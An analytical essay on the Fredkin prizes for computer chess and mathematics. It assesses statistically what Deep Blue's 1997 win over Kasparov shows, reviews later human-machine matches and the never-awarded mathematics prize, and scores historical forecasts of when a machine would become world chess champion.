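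Schaeffer and Plaat noted that Deep Blue had shown it could compete with Kasparov but had not played any other leading grandmaster at full strength. They suspected that Karpov's patient style might have given it more trouble. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess in New York but failed to take his chances.

### What six games can show

Deep Blue scored 3½ points from six, or 58.3%. The performance formula turns this into a rating lead of

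400 × log10(0.583 / 0.417) ≈ 58 points

With Kasparov at 2820, Deep Blue's performance rating was therefore about 2878. Three of the six games were draws, which reduces the random variation, but the standard error is still about 100 points:

√(0.583 × 0.417 − 0.5/4) / (0.00576 × 0.583 × 0.417 × √6) ≈ 100

The 95% range for the true rating difference runs from about 140 points in Kasparov's favour to about 255 in Deep Blue's. The players would have needed to keep scoring at the same rate for about 70 games before Deep Blue's observed lead of 58 points was two standard errors above zero.

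The table shows how often machines of different strengths would win such a match, assuming that half of the games are drawn, as in New York, and that the players' strengths stay constant. It also gives the figures for a match of 24 games.

| Deep Blue's true strength | Chance of winning over 6 games | Chance of winning over 24 games |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points above Kasparov | 59% | 81% |
| Equal to Kasparov | 39% | 44% |
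| 50 points below | 21% | 12% |
| 100 points below | 9% | 1% |

A machine 50 points weaker than Kasparov would have won about one in five six-game matches against him. Deep Blue's victory in New York is good evidence that it was not several hundred points weaker than Kasparov, as Deep Thought had been in 1989, but it does very little to show which of the two was better in May 1997.

The assumption of constant strength probably makes these figures look more precise than they are. Kasparov said the second game damaged his play in the rest of the match, and he lost the sixth to an opening mistake he would not normally have made. If one bad result makes another more likely, the six games provide less information than six independent games would.

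The two matches do not clearly show that the machine had improved, either. Deep Blue performed 120 points below Kasparov in 1996 and 58 points above him in 1997, a gain of 178 points, but the standard error of that gain is about 155. Better evidence comes from grandmasters who watched both matches and found that the second machine played noticeably differently, with fewer and less serious mistakes.

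Deep Blue's speed gives a separate but equally loose estimate of its strength. It examined about 180 times as many positions a second as Deep Thought. Assuming each extra half-move took six times as much work, Deep Blue could search about 2.9 half-moves deeper. If each was worth between 100 and 200 rating points, Deep Blue should have been 290 to 580 points stronger than Deep Thought, which played at about 2450 to 2480 on the FIDE scale. That puts Deep Blue between roughly 2740 and 3060, before any allowance for its better chess knowledge. Kasparov's 2820 is towards the lower end of that range.

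The largest of the three prizes was decided by the fewest games. Belle needed about two dozen games for an established rating and Deep Thought needed 25, while Deep Blue won twenty times as much money as Belle in a six-game match. The final prize was for beating a particular person, so the match score was enough to decide it.

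## Later tests of the 1997 result, and the mathematics prize, 1984 to 2026

IBM retired Deep Blue after the 1997 match, so nobody could test it again. But later programs played the world's best players, and modern chess engines can grade each move of the 1997 match. In the later matches, machines were level with the champions in 2002 and 2003 and clearly ahead by 2006. The engines' grades for Deep Blue and Kasparov are too close to show which played better.

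### Level with the champions, 2002 and 2003

Computers overtook top players sooner at fast time limits than at slow ones. In 1998 a commercial program, Rebel 10, beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, 5–3. Only two of the eight games used tournament time limits, and Anand scored 1½ points in them.

Vladimir Kramnik, who had won Kasparov's title in 2000, played eight games against the commercial program Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. The conditions addressed several of Kasparov's complaints about New York. The programmers froze Deep Fritz before the match, and Kramnik had a copy to practise against for several months. If a game lasted more than 56 moves, he could adjourn it overnight and use the program to analyse the position.

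Kramnik won the second and third games by playing quietly for advantages too far ahead for Deep Fritz to calculate. He lost the fifth to a blunder and the sixth after giving up a piece for an attack, and the match ended 4–4. Later analysis suggests that the program could not have forced a win from the final position of the sixth game. If so, Kramnik resigned a drawn game, as Kasparov had in 1997, and lost the half point that would have won him the match.

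Kasparov drew both of his matches in 2003, 3–3 against Deep Junior and 2–2 against X3D Fritz. The organisers billed the Deep Junior match as FIDE's "Man vs. Machine" world championship, so it came closer than Deep Blue's match to the "official competition" in the 1980 prize terms. In the last game of the Deep Junior match, Kasparov offered a draw from a decent position because he feared blundering.

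Over the three matches, the programs scored nine points from 18 games. With ten draws, the estimated rating difference has a standard error of about 55 points, so the programs were probably within 110 rating points of Kramnik and Kasparov.

The draws against programs five years newer don't show that Deep Blue was weaker than Kasparov, because those programs ran on ordinary computers. Deep Junior examined about three million positions a second, against Deep Blue's 126 million, and its opponent had been able to study it. The draws show that Kasparov might have done better in 1997 with a copy of Deep Blue to study, but they don't show how Deep Blue would have done against Deep Fritz.

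### Clearly ahead by 2006

The even results stopped in 2004. That October, three programs beat a team of three grandmasters 8½–3½ in Bilbao, Spain. Programs won a second team match there 8–4 in November 2005. Ruslan Ponomariov's victory over Fritz in the second match is the last known human win against a top machine under normal tournament conditions.

The strongest machine was Hydra, whose 2005 version used special hardware and 64 processors. It scored 6½ from eight games in Bilbao and, in June 2005, beat Michael Adams, the world number seven, 5½–½. Across these 14 games it won ten, drew four and lost none. Under the performance formula, that score corresponds to a rating about 310 points above its opponents' average, with a standard error of about 85. Most of its opponents were rated around 2700, so Hydra performed at roughly 3000, almost two standard errors above Kasparov's highest rating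 of 2851. The best machine had therefore probably passed the best human by mid-2005.

Kramnik, the champion, lost a six-game match to a new version of Deep Fritz in Bonn between 25 November and 5 December 2006. The score was 4–2, with four draws. The program ran on a computer with two Intel processors and examined eight million positions a second. Kramnik had received a copy in mid-October, although the final version had a newer opening library. During each game he could see the program's display while it was playing from that library.

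Kramnik lost one game in Bonn by overlooking a checkmate in one move in an even position. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the score would have been 3½–2½, as in New York in 1997. On its own, the Bonn match was only slightly better evidence than the 1997 match. It was convincing because it came after Hydra's results and two lopsided team matches. Monroe Newborn, who had spent decades organising computer championships, said "the science is done" and saw no point in another match.

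By 2008 the program Rybka was giving grandmasters a handicap, such as a pawn and the first move. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9½ points in ten games at a tournament in Buenos Aires, a performance rating of 2898. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about an eighth of Belle's speed in 1983.

Regan credits much of the gain to a search method called late move reductions, in which the program searches only the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. Along with related shortcuts, this cut the growth of the search from about sixfold to less than twofold for each extra half-move. In three minutes the phone could examine 3.6 million positions, enough for about eight half-moves at sixfold growth and about 22 at twofold. With these shortcuts, the program sometimes misses a move it would once have found. Jonathan Schaeffer, writing for ChessBase,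 rates today's programs at almost 4000, though ratings that high come from games between computers and do not translate directly to the human scale.

### Rating the moves instead of the results

The results of six games contain little information, but each side made a couple of hundred moves in those games. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, uses the moves, not the results, to calculate what he calls an Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR).

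An engine, here Rybka 3, first scores nearly every legal move in each position. Regan then fits a statistical model to thousands of games by players rated from 1600 to 2700, to learn how often players at each level choose inferior moves and how much those moves weaken their positions. Given a new set of moves, the model finds the rating that best matches their quality. It leaves out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead. It also adjusts for the larger errors players make when one side already has a clear advantage.

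Engine scores probably measure something real about human play. In games between evenly matched players, the engine's score predicts results along almost the same kind of curve as the Elo formula, and the curve is steeper for stronger players. Regan estimates that a given advantage is about 60% more "vivid" to players rated in the 2600s than to players rated in the 1600s.

The table gives his figures for the main matches against world champions and for Kasparov's two matches of 2003. The ranges extend two standard errors above and below each figure.

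| Match | Machine's score | Machine's IPR | Human's IPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1996 | 2 from 6 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 3½ from 6 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2002 | 4 from 8 | 3055 ± 140 | 2885 ± 155 |
| Deep Junior–Kasparov, 2003 | 3 from 6 | 2855 ± 275 | 2750 ± 305 |
| X3D Fritz–Kasparov, 2003 | 2 from 4 | 2955 ± 175 | 2475 ± 395 |
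| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2006 | 4 from 6 | 2985 ± 160 | 2740 ± 265 |

Deep Blue's moves in 1997 rated 265 points higher than Kasparov's. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of that gap is about 160 points, and equally accurate players would produce so large a gap only about one time in 20. Taken at face value, this is fairly strong evidence that Deep Blue was the better player.

The 1997 figure should not be taken at face value, because the same method puts Deep Blue 305 rating points ahead in 1996, when it lost 4–2. The machine has the higher IPR in every match in the table. Leaving out 1997, the machines' average advantage, weighted by the number of games, is 240 rating points. Under the Elo formula, that advantage would give them 24 points from 30 games, but they scored 15.

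So the method appears to favour machines over humans by roughly 240 points. Subtracting that from the 1997 gap leaves Deep Blue 25 points ahead, with a standard error of about 180. The correction is crude because the bias may differ from one program to another, but the result, like the match score, is a small lead for Deep Blue that could easily be luck.

Regan gives the likely reasons for the bias. An IPR measures a player's accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems the player sets an opponent, and it does so by measuring similarity to Rybka 3, itself a machine. A human who steers for positions that computers misunderstand may get no credit for it. The machines' ratings also lie above 2700, beyond the range of the games used to train the model.

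Kasparov's figure of 2585 leaves out the two decisions that did most to lose him the 1997 match. The model excludes his fatal mistake in the last game because it came on move seven, and his resignation in a drawn position in game 2 because resigning is not a move.

Regan was working on a version that used the stronger engines Komodo and Stockfish. They would score individual moves more accurately, but there would still be only 205 Deep Blue moves to score. The rating already estimated from those moves has a standard error of 95 points, only slightly smaller than the 100 or so from the six game results.

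The same table covers the earlier prize winners. Deep Thought's IPR at Long Beach was 2780 ± 230, well above the intermediate prize's requirement. Belle's IPR at the 1983 U.S. Open was 2180 ± 300, consistent with a borderline master. But Belle's score there is listed as 5½ points from ten games, while Wall reported 8½ from 12. Unless some of the ten games came from another event, one total must be wrong, because two more games cannot add three points. This discrepancy makes the usual explanation for Belle's rise to 2203 less certain.

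### The mathematics prize

In January 1984 Fredkin's foundation offered a second $100,000 prize, for the first computer to make a major mathematical discovery. Carnegie Mellon was again the trustee. According to the announcement that Amarel circulated, the prize was for "a mathematical work of distinction" in which a program had found some of the pivotal ideas automatically. Those ideas could not already be "implicit" in the program, so a programmer could not win by building in the key step.

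Those words needed much interpretation. Woody Bledsoe of the University of Texas, who worked on computer proofs, was to lead a committee that would write the rules. Most of its other 11 members were mathematicians, including Paul Halmos and Daniel Gorenstein. John McCarthy was also a member. Raj Reddy, who directed Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, said researchers in mathematics and artificial intelligence would then review the criteria.

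McCarthy had been thinking about such prizes since at least January 1981, when he suggested a much narrower one. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by having a computer check a large number of cases. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. McCarthy worried that authors and even referees might be too ready to believe that a program written for one proof was correct. He proposed a prize for the first computer-checked proof that such a program was correct.

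A week after the mathematics prize was announced, a contributor to the newsletter that had carried Amarel's notice wrote that he had heard the four-colour proof was wrong but did not know whether to believe it.

#### The Leibniz Prize

In the mid-1980s the foundation asked the American Mathematical Society (AMS) to appoint a committee and take over the awards. The AMS's *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes* describes three prizes. The Leibniz Prize was for proving a "substantial" theorem with a computer in a major role. The society does not give the amounts, but this was almost certainly the $100,000 prize under a new name, since it was the only one of the three for a major new theorem.

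To win the mathematics prize, a result had to be a candidate for one of the American Mathematical Society's established prizes, such as the Cole or Veblen, or even for a Fields Medal. The proof had to be at least as sophisticated as the proofs of classical theorems, such as the Fundamental Theorem of Algebra, were when they first appeared. The computer also had to be more than an "auxiliary", perhaps by contributing a new technique or a useful definition.

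The last condition was looser than the 1984 wording, which required the program to find pivotal ideas by itself. The four-colour proof would have failed the earlier test because its main ideas came from people. Under the later condition, a committee could have argued about whether checking all those cases was a major or an auxiliary role.

The chess prizes left much less room for dispute because they measured something narrower than what most people cared about, and anyone could check a rating or a match score. The Leibniz criteria were based directly on what mathematicians value, so mathematicians had to decide whether a candidate had met them.

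#### The smaller awards

The other two mathematics prizes honoured past work and promising research. They did not reward steps towards the main prize, unlike the chess prizes for reaching master and grandmaster level.

| Year | Milestone Prize, for foundational work | Current Prize, for promising research |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Hao Wang | Lawrence Wos and Steven Winker |
| 1984 | J. Alan Robinson | none listed |
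| 1991 | Woody Bledsoe | Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore |

The judges and the winners came from the same small field. According to an AMS contents list, McCarthy helped write the citation for Wang, and Boyer helped write the one for Wos and Winker eight years before he won the same prize. Bledsoe had led the original rules committee, but a different committee, appointed by the society, chose the 1991 winners, and there is no sign of favouritism. Still, these awards had no formula like the one that decided the chess prize, which was why Berliner's conflict of interest there had mattered little.

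#### What became of the $100,000

The AMS lists no winner of the Leibniz Prize. It says the prize "was to be awarded", while the other two were "awarded periodically", and that support for all three has since been withdrawn, without giving a date or reason. The main sum was therefore almost certainly never paid, and a computer proof that met the standard today would not win it.

A proof from October 1996 shows how hard the decision could have been. Seven months before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a program called EQP solved a problem that Herbert Robbins had posed at Harvard in the 1930s. Robbins had asked whether a particular short set of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic. According to the journal Mathesis Universalis (1997), some of the century's great mathematicians had worked on the problem.

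There was a good case that EQP worked autonomously, since William McCune, who ran it at Argonne National Laboratory, did not know the solution beforehand. But he wrote that the work was "not a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He made many runs, studying the output and adjusting the search settings between them. A strict judge could have said that McCune was guiding the search. The counterargument would have been that the program still found the proof, and that Deep Blue's team also adjusted its machine between games.

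Importance was probably the greater obstacle. The problem was old and able people had failed to solve it, but that alone does not make a theorem a contender for a Fields Medal, so someone could accept the proof and still doubt that it deserved the prize.

### The Milestone Prize returns, 2026

In 2026 the society revived one of the three names with new money. AMS's *Milestone Prize for Foundational Work in Formal Verification* (2026) offers $5,000 a year. The AI for Math Fund, financed by the trading firm XTX Markets, pays for it. In *Milestone Prize in Formal Verification*, Riehl (2026) encouraged colleagues to apply for the prize, which she called "newly created/resurrected".

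Formal verification means writing a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. The new prize is therefore closer to McCarthy's 1981 suggestion than to the $100,000 offer of 1984. A checked proof removes the kind of doubt people had about the four-colour theorem, as long as the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

Checking a proof doesn't establish that the theorem matters. Under the 2026 terms, people on a selection committee must still decide which work is "notable" and will "catalyze future formalization projects". The terms have no rule about how much of the work a computer must do, so the committee can avoid the question of autonomy that EQP raised. The money goes to the work's "named authors", which makes the award easy to pay but leaves open whether the author list reflects who or what had the ideas.

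## Scoring the forecasts against the three dates

Forecasts can be tested against three dates from the chess prize, but none from the mathematics prize. Belle reached a master's rating in September 1983, Deep Thought completed its 25 games in November 1988, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. Between 1980 and 1990, at least 17 forecasters predicted when a machine would become world champion or said that none ever would. The median of their first answers was 2000, three years too late. Berliner's 1988 estimate was off by about a year, but in 1982 he had guessed 1990.

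Hardly anyone seems to have predicted when either of the first two prizes would be won. The closest forecasts are about related events, such as a computer's first win over a grandmaster.

### What people forecast

Thompson was already pessimistic in 1981. In *John McCarthy and computer chess*, a message to an early online discussion group, mclure (1981) reported that Thompson expected a computer champion in 25 to 30 years. mclure's own guess was 25 to 40 years. Thompson thought that brute-force search, which examines every move to a set depth, might have hit a "brick wall". Deep Thought got past this supposed limit seven years later.

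In 1984 a panel at the ACM's national conference failed to agree on a date. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) lists the answers. Newborn said five years. Hyatt and Tony Scherzer, whose program Bebe had come second in the 1983 world championship, said around the end of the century. Thompson said only that it was inevitable eventually. Marsland said never, "or not until the limits on human skill are known".

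The panel mostly disagreed about when a computer would beat the best human. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes the panel as split over whether this would ever happen, which probably overstates the disagreement. Marsland (1986), in *Chess by Computer*, admitted to saying "never" only "in bleak moments" and had no real doubt that programmers could solve the problem.

The largest sample comes from the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, where 43 computer scientists and strong players named a year. Phelps and Whitley (1993), in a later online discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, took the results from a book by Levy and Newborn. The years given had a median of about 2000, but a few very late dates, including Levy's own of 2014, pulled the mean up to 2005. Levy's 1986 forecast of 1994 was much closer. He made it by extending a graph of programs' performance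 ratings, presumably in his article *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986).

Deep Thought's builders were among the optimists. In Edmonton, Hsu predicted 1994, and a year later he and his colleagues wrote that their next machine might prevail "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov had told them that such a machine could defeat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" In a 1989 interview translated in *Chess and Computers*, he called the idea of a computer champion "Ridiculous!" The COMPUTE! magazine item *Deep Thought* (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the ACM expected a computer champion within four years.

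By then Thompson had become more hopeful. In the preface to a collection of papers on computer chess, Thompson (1990) described victory over the world champion as "in sight", and the editors wrote in their foreword that Kasparov had perhaps "a few years" before a computer beat him. Neither phrase is precise enough to score.

Hyatt, by contrast, pushed his forecast back. He had answered 2000 in Edmonton, but in March 1993 he said between 2010 and 2020. His program could not judge whether an isolated passed pawn, one with a clear path forward but no neighbouring pawns to defend it, would win the game or be lost, because the answer often lay deeper than any search could reach. He was right that evaluation mattered, since IBM's team spent most of the year before the 1997 match on it. But the problem took far less time to overcome than he expected, and his new forecast was at least ten years further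 off than his old one.

In the table, a positive error means the predicted year was later than the actual one. For forecasts that said "by" or "within", the error is measured from the last year allowed, so a forecast with a positive error can still have come true.

| Forecaster | Made | Threshold | Forecast | Reached | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berliner | 1980–82 | Final prize | about 1990 | 1997 | −7 |
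| Berliner | 1988 | Final prize | by 1998 | 1997 | +1 |
| Thompson | 1981 | Final prize | 2006–2011 | 1997 | +9 to +14 |
| Thompson | 1982 | Final prize | after 2002 | 1997 | more than +5 |
| Newborn | 1982 | Final prize | by 1987 | 1997 | −10 |
| Newborn | 1984 | Final prize | 1989 | 1997 | −8 |
| Dan and Kathe Spracklen | 1982 | Final prize | 1997 | 1997 | 0 |
| Hyatt | 1982 | Final prize | by 2002 | 1997 | +5 |
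| Hyatt | 1984, 1989 | Final prize | about 2000 | 1997 | +3 |
| Hyatt | 1993 | Final prize | 2010–2020 | 1997 | +13 to +23 |
| Scherzer | 1984 | Final prize | about 2000 | 1997 | +3 |
| Marsland | 1984 | Final prize | never, with a qualification | 1997 | no date |
| Levy | 1986 | Final prize | 1994 | 1997 | −3 |
| Levy | 1989 | Final prize | 2014 | 1997 | +17 |
| Hsu | 1989 | Final prize | 1994 | 1997 | −3 |
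| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Final prize | 1992 at the earliest | 1997 | −5 |
| Larry Kaufman | 1989 | Final prize | 1995 | 1997 | −2 |
| David Cahlander | 1989 | Final prize | never | 1997 | no date |
| Mike Valvo | 1982 | Final prize | 1992 | 1997 | −5 |
| mclure | 1981 | Final prize | 2006–2021 | 1997 | +9 to +24 |
| Mednis | 1982 | Final prize | never | 1997 | no date |
| Kasparov | 1989 | Final prize | never | 1997 | no date |
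| Adams | 1990 | Final prize | by 1994 | 1997 | −3 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1990 | Final prize | 2000 | 1997 | +3 |
| Levy | 1984 | Tournament win over a grandmaster | by 1994 | 1988 | +6 |
| Steven Edwards | 1985 | USCF rating of 2400 | by 1990 | 1988 | +2 |
| Kasparov | 1988 | Win over a grandmaster | not before 2000 | 1988 | at least +12 |

The forecasters answered slightly different questions. Participants in the Edmonton survey predicted when a program would be "able to defeat" the champion, which could mean in a game or a match. Hyatt, one of the participants, said in 1993 that they had meant a match. If a single game was enough, the milestone was reached in February 1996.

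The median of the forecasters' first answers about the champion is 2000, three years late, counting "never" as later than any date. Their last answers give the same median. Individual forecasters were typically further off, with a median error of five years when early and late misses count equally. The table omits some casual guesses from the 1993 discussion, but including them doesn't change the median date.

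### Picking the forecasts that came true

With this many forecasts, a few close ones are likely by luck, so the accuracy of the Spracklens' 1982 forecast and Berliner's from 1988 doesn't show that experts could date the event almost exactly. If 13 people each picked a year at random between 1985 and 2014, the chance that at least one would land within a year of 1997 would be about 75%.

Later accounts can also make a forecast look more accurate. The writer and inventor Ray Kurzweil included a chronology of the future in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. The version posted by Kurzweil Technologies lists a computer as world champion in 2000. In a column a few years later, Kurzweil described his forecast as "by the end of the decade". After the match, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* credited the same book with predicting a computer victory by 1998. Unless the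 book gives that date elsewhere, the article made the forecast look two years more accurate than it was.

Berliner had stronger reasons for his 1988 date than for his guess of 1990. Whether he deserves credit for the 1988 date depends on the method behind it, not on a single close result.

### Berliner's straight line

Berliner explained his method in *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*. He started with MacHack VI, the first program strong enough to measure on the USCF scale, which had a rating of about 1440 in 1966–67. Hitech reached 2405 in July 1988. The gain over 22 years was

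(2405 − 1440) / 22 = 43.9 points a year

Berliner rounded this to 45 and said that other analysts had found the same figure. He wrote that if progress continued at that rate, a computer would be champion by 1998.

He did not give the rating he was aiming for. Ten more years at 45 points a year would take Hitech's 2405 to 2855, which is within the range of 2830 to 2860 that Hsu gave for Kasparov on the USCF scale in the AIList Digest that December. Using Hsu's range and the unrounded pace, the remaining time was

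(2830 − 2405) / 43.9 = 9.7 years

(2860 − 2405) / 43.9 = 10.4 years

The line therefore reaches Kasparov between March and December 1998, some 10 to 19 months after Deep Blue's win.

A line through two points always fits those two points. The ratings in between are a better test. If the line starts in July 1966, 22 years before Hitech's 2405, it gives:

| Date | Machine | Actual rating | Rating on the line | Difference |
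|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | CHESS 4.6 | about 1900 | 1925 | −25 |
| September 1983 | Belle | 2203 | 2192 | +11 |
| October 1985 | Hitech | 2233 | 2284 | −51 |
| July 1986 | Hitech | 2359 | 2317 | +42 |
| November 1988 | Deep Thought | 2551 | 2420 | +131 |

The line fits less well in the early 1970s, when it was already above 1600 and the best programs were still at about 1400 to 1600. After that, it fits well until Deep Thought. The Chessprogramming wiki gives Deep Thought's rating after Long Beach as 2551, four months after Berliner's last data point.

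Berliner qualified the projection, warning that progress had not been continuous and that it was "very difficult to predict exactly what is required" to beat a champion. He also expected the very best players to keep finding weaknesses until programmers had filled most of the gaps in their machines' chess knowledge.

### The same sum from each milestone

The next table repeats the calculation for the date each prize was won. Each pace is worked out using only ratings available at the time, but the champion's level is always 2845, the middle of Hsu's range. Dates are rounded down to the calendar year.

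| Starting point | Pace in points a year | Master prize | Intermediate prize | Final prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS 4.9 in 1980, about 2000 | 40, since MacHack | 1985 | 1992 | 2001 |
| CHESS 4.9 in 1980, about 2000 | 60, since 1970 | 1983 | 1988 | 1994 |
| Belle in 1983, 2203 | 45, since MacHack | won | 1990 | 1998 |
| Deep Thought in 1988, 2551 | 44, Berliner's pace | won | won | 1995 |
| Deep Thought in 1988, 2551 | 67, since Belle | won | won | 1993 |
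| Actual date | | 1983 | 1988 | 1997 |

A forecaster in 1983 would have used Karpov's rating as the target, not Kasparov's. Karpov's FIDE rating was a little above 2700, or about 2770 to 2810 on the USCF scale if Hsu's gap between the two scales already applied. With that target, the Belle row gives 1996 or 1997 for the final prize.

A forecast starting from Deep Thought's rating misses by two years if it uses the long-run pace and by four if it uses the pace since Belle. One reason the shorter period does worse is that errors in its first and last ratings have a larger effect on the pace. If each rating has an error of about 50 points, the difference between them has an error of about 71. That is an error of 14 points a year over the five years from Belle to Deep Thought, but only about three points a year over 22 years.

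The other reason is that progress came in jumps, when a team built a much faster machine. The short period began with Belle almost on Berliner's line and ended with Deep Thought 131 points above it. Without that jump, the pace since 1983 would have been 42 points a year. A forecaster who used 67 points a year assumed that jumps like Deep Thought's would continue at the same rate, but the next big one did not come for more than seven years.

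Later research also supports the slower pace. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found an average gain of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019. (The first author is Neil Thompson, not Belle's Ken Thompson.)

A shorter baseline sometimes gave a better forecast. In 1980, extrapolating the pace of the previous decade would have given the right year for both of the smaller prizes, while extrapolating the pace since MacHack would have been two years late for the first and four years late for the second. Luck played a large part in the exact matches, because the ratings of 1400 and 2000 used for the shorter trend are round numbers. But progress had sped up after 1970, and a long average is slow to reflect such a change. In 1988, nobody could tell from the ratings alone whether Deep Thought was a one-time jump or the start of a faster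 trend.

### Forecasting from speed

Hsu and colleagues based their forecast on hardware. They expected their next machine to examine more than a billion positions a second, over 1,000 times as many as Deep Thought, and to play at a rating of 3400. That was 800 points above their current machine, or about 80 points for each doubling of speed.

Others expected smaller rating gains from faster computers. Robinson (1995) used 40 points per doubling of speed for ratings above 2500, and warned against the overconfidence that had led computer scientists to lose bets to Levy. Thompson and colleagues estimate a gain of 242 points for each tenfold increase in speed, or about 73 per doubling, and quote a Deep Blue team planning figure of 200, or about 60 per doubling.

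Deep Blue's actual speed in 1997 allows a rough check of the forecasts. It examined about 170 times as many positions a second as Deep Thought, which is 7.4 doublings of speed. The table adds the rating gain expected from those doublings to 2600, the rating that Hsu's team gave Deep Thought.

| Points per doubling | Basis | Expected USCF rating of Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Robinson | 2900 |
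| 60 | Deep Blue team's planning figure | 3040 |
| 73 | Thompson and colleagues | 3140 |
| 80 | Hsu and colleagues in 1990 | 3190 |

Deep Blue's performance rating against Kasparov in 1997 was 2878 on the FIDE scale, or about 2950 to 2980 on the USCF scale, with a standard error of 100. The first two figures fit this result well. The figure of 80 is more than two standard errors too high, even before allowing for the improvements in Deep Blue's chess knowledge.

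The 1992 forecast was wrong mainly because the machine was late. A working chip arrived only in 1996, and even in 1997 Deep Blue ran at about an eighth of the planned speed. Unlike a forecast based on a design, a forecast based on past ratings already includes typical delays, because the ratings come from finished machines.

### How much the fit depends on choices

Other reasonable inputs would have changed Berliner's result. Each row below varies the calculation that starts from Hitech's rating of 2405 and uses 2845 as the target.

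| Change | Date for the champion |
|---|---|
| None | mid-1998 |
| MacHack at 1523 instead of 1440 | 1999 |
| MacHack at 1820, its best tournament performance | 2005 |
| Deep Thought's 2551 as the latest rating, with the pace recalculated | late 1994 |
| Kasparov at 2760, without converting from FIDE | 1996 |
| Kasparov's 1997 rating, converted to the USCF scale | end of 1999 |

ChessBase quotes MacHack's author, Richard Greenblatt, as saying he believed the program's official USCF rating was 1523. He was speaking from memory some 25 years later, and Berliner's figure of 1440 may be an earlier rating. Choosing between the two figures changes the result by only a year. The 1820 row shows the effect of comparing one program's best weekend performance with another's established rating.

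The conversion between the federations' ratings matters more. Without it, Berliner's pace gives August 1996, which happens to be slightly closer to the actual date than the result of the correct calculation. The present-day conversion puts Kasparov's 2760 at 2835 on the USCF scale, within Hsu's range. The uncertainty inside that range shifts the forecast date by only about eight months.

Kasparov was also improving. His FIDE rating rose from 2760 in late 1988 to 2820 in 1997, about seven points a year, so machines gaining 44 points a year were catching up with him by only about 37. If Hsu's gap between the USCF and FIDE scales still applied in 1997, Kasparov's rating was equivalent to 2890 to 2920 on the USCF scale. It may have been somewhat lower, because USCF ratings had begun to deflate by then.

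Two errors in Berliner's calculation partly cancelled. He started from Hitech's level when Deep Thought was already stronger, which made the forecast later, but he also assumed the champion's level would not rise, which made it earlier. Had he started from Deep Thought and used Kasparov's 1997 level as the target, his pace of 44 points a year would have given the end of 1996. His estimate of the pace was therefore good, but the published date was accurate partly by luck.

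### Equal strength and a won match

Berliner's line predicts when a machine's rating will equal the champion's. The final prize depended on winning a match, which can happen well before or after that. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* dates equality in ratings to 2006, when the top machine rating on a Swedish list passed the top human rating. That list relies mostly on games between programs, but Hydra's results against humans suggest a similar date, 2005. Berliner's forecast of 1998 was seven or eight years earlier than these dates.

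Repeated attempts tend to make the first win come earlier. Suppose a machine plays the champion in a six-game match every year, starting 100 points behind and gaining 37 a year. Using the match odds for 1997, it would win the first match about 9% of the time, the second 18% and the third 30%. After three matches, it would have a nearly even chance of having won at least one, while still being about 25 points weaker than the champion.

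Matches were rare because someone had to pay for them and the champion had to agree. In the 1993 discussion, Paul Rubin predicted that a machine would never win a match, because no champion who had lost a game to one would risk a match. Abhay Thorat expected the champion to play for "lots & lots" of money. Kasparov lost a game to a machine in 1996 and returned the next year for a match with a $1.1 million purse, which the Fredkin Prize alone could not have paid for.

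Without IBM, the first match win over a champion might have come much later. The commercial programs that played Kramnik and Kasparov in 2002 and 2003 drew their matches, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik in 2006. If that had been the first win, Thompson's 1981 forecast of 25 to 30 years would have been right and Berliner's would have been eight years early. The ranking of the forecasters therefore depends partly on IBM's decision in 1989 to build a chess machine.

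### What the intermediate stages added

The smaller prizes gave forecasters dated results that outsiders could check. Machines reached 2200 in September 1983 and 2500 in November 1988, a pace of 58 points a year. From those two results alone, a forecaster could have expected them to reach Kasparov's level at the end of 1994. That estimate is closer to the actual date than most of the individual forecasts in the table, although it ignores how far Deep Thought had exceeded 2500.

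The forecast for the final prize became more accurate after Belle, then less accurate after Deep Thought. In 1980, the pace of progress since MacHack implied a date of 2001, four years too late. After Belle, the pace since MacHack implied 1998, one year too late. After Deep Thought, Berliner's similar pace implied 1995, two years too early. Both machines arrived ahead of the trend, so each result made the forecast date earlier, and the second moved it too far.

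Edwards made a similar mistake with his own money. In 1985 he bet $50 that a program would reach 2400 by the end of 1990, and he won when Hitech did. He then went double or nothing on a program becoming world champion by the end of 1995, and lost because Deep Blue's victory came about 16 months too late.

The stages were more useful for testing arguments that machines would never beat the world champion. Mednis had argued in 1982 that progress would get harder near the top. Programs gained about 45 rating points a year between MacHack and Belle, and 67 a year between Belle and Deep Thought. If Deep Blue was Kasparov's equal in 1997, they then gained about 40 to 44 a year. Progress slowed after 1988, but only to about the rate before Belle. By the time Deep Thought won the intermediate prize, anyone defending Mednis's argument had to explain why the difficulty would begin only above a rating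 of 2551.

The first two stages measured ratings, so they could provide little evidence about whether a sponsor would pay for a match, whether the champion would accept or whether he would play badly. The last stage also depended on these conditions. A stage closer to the last one, such as winning a match against a top-ten player, would have tested some of them.

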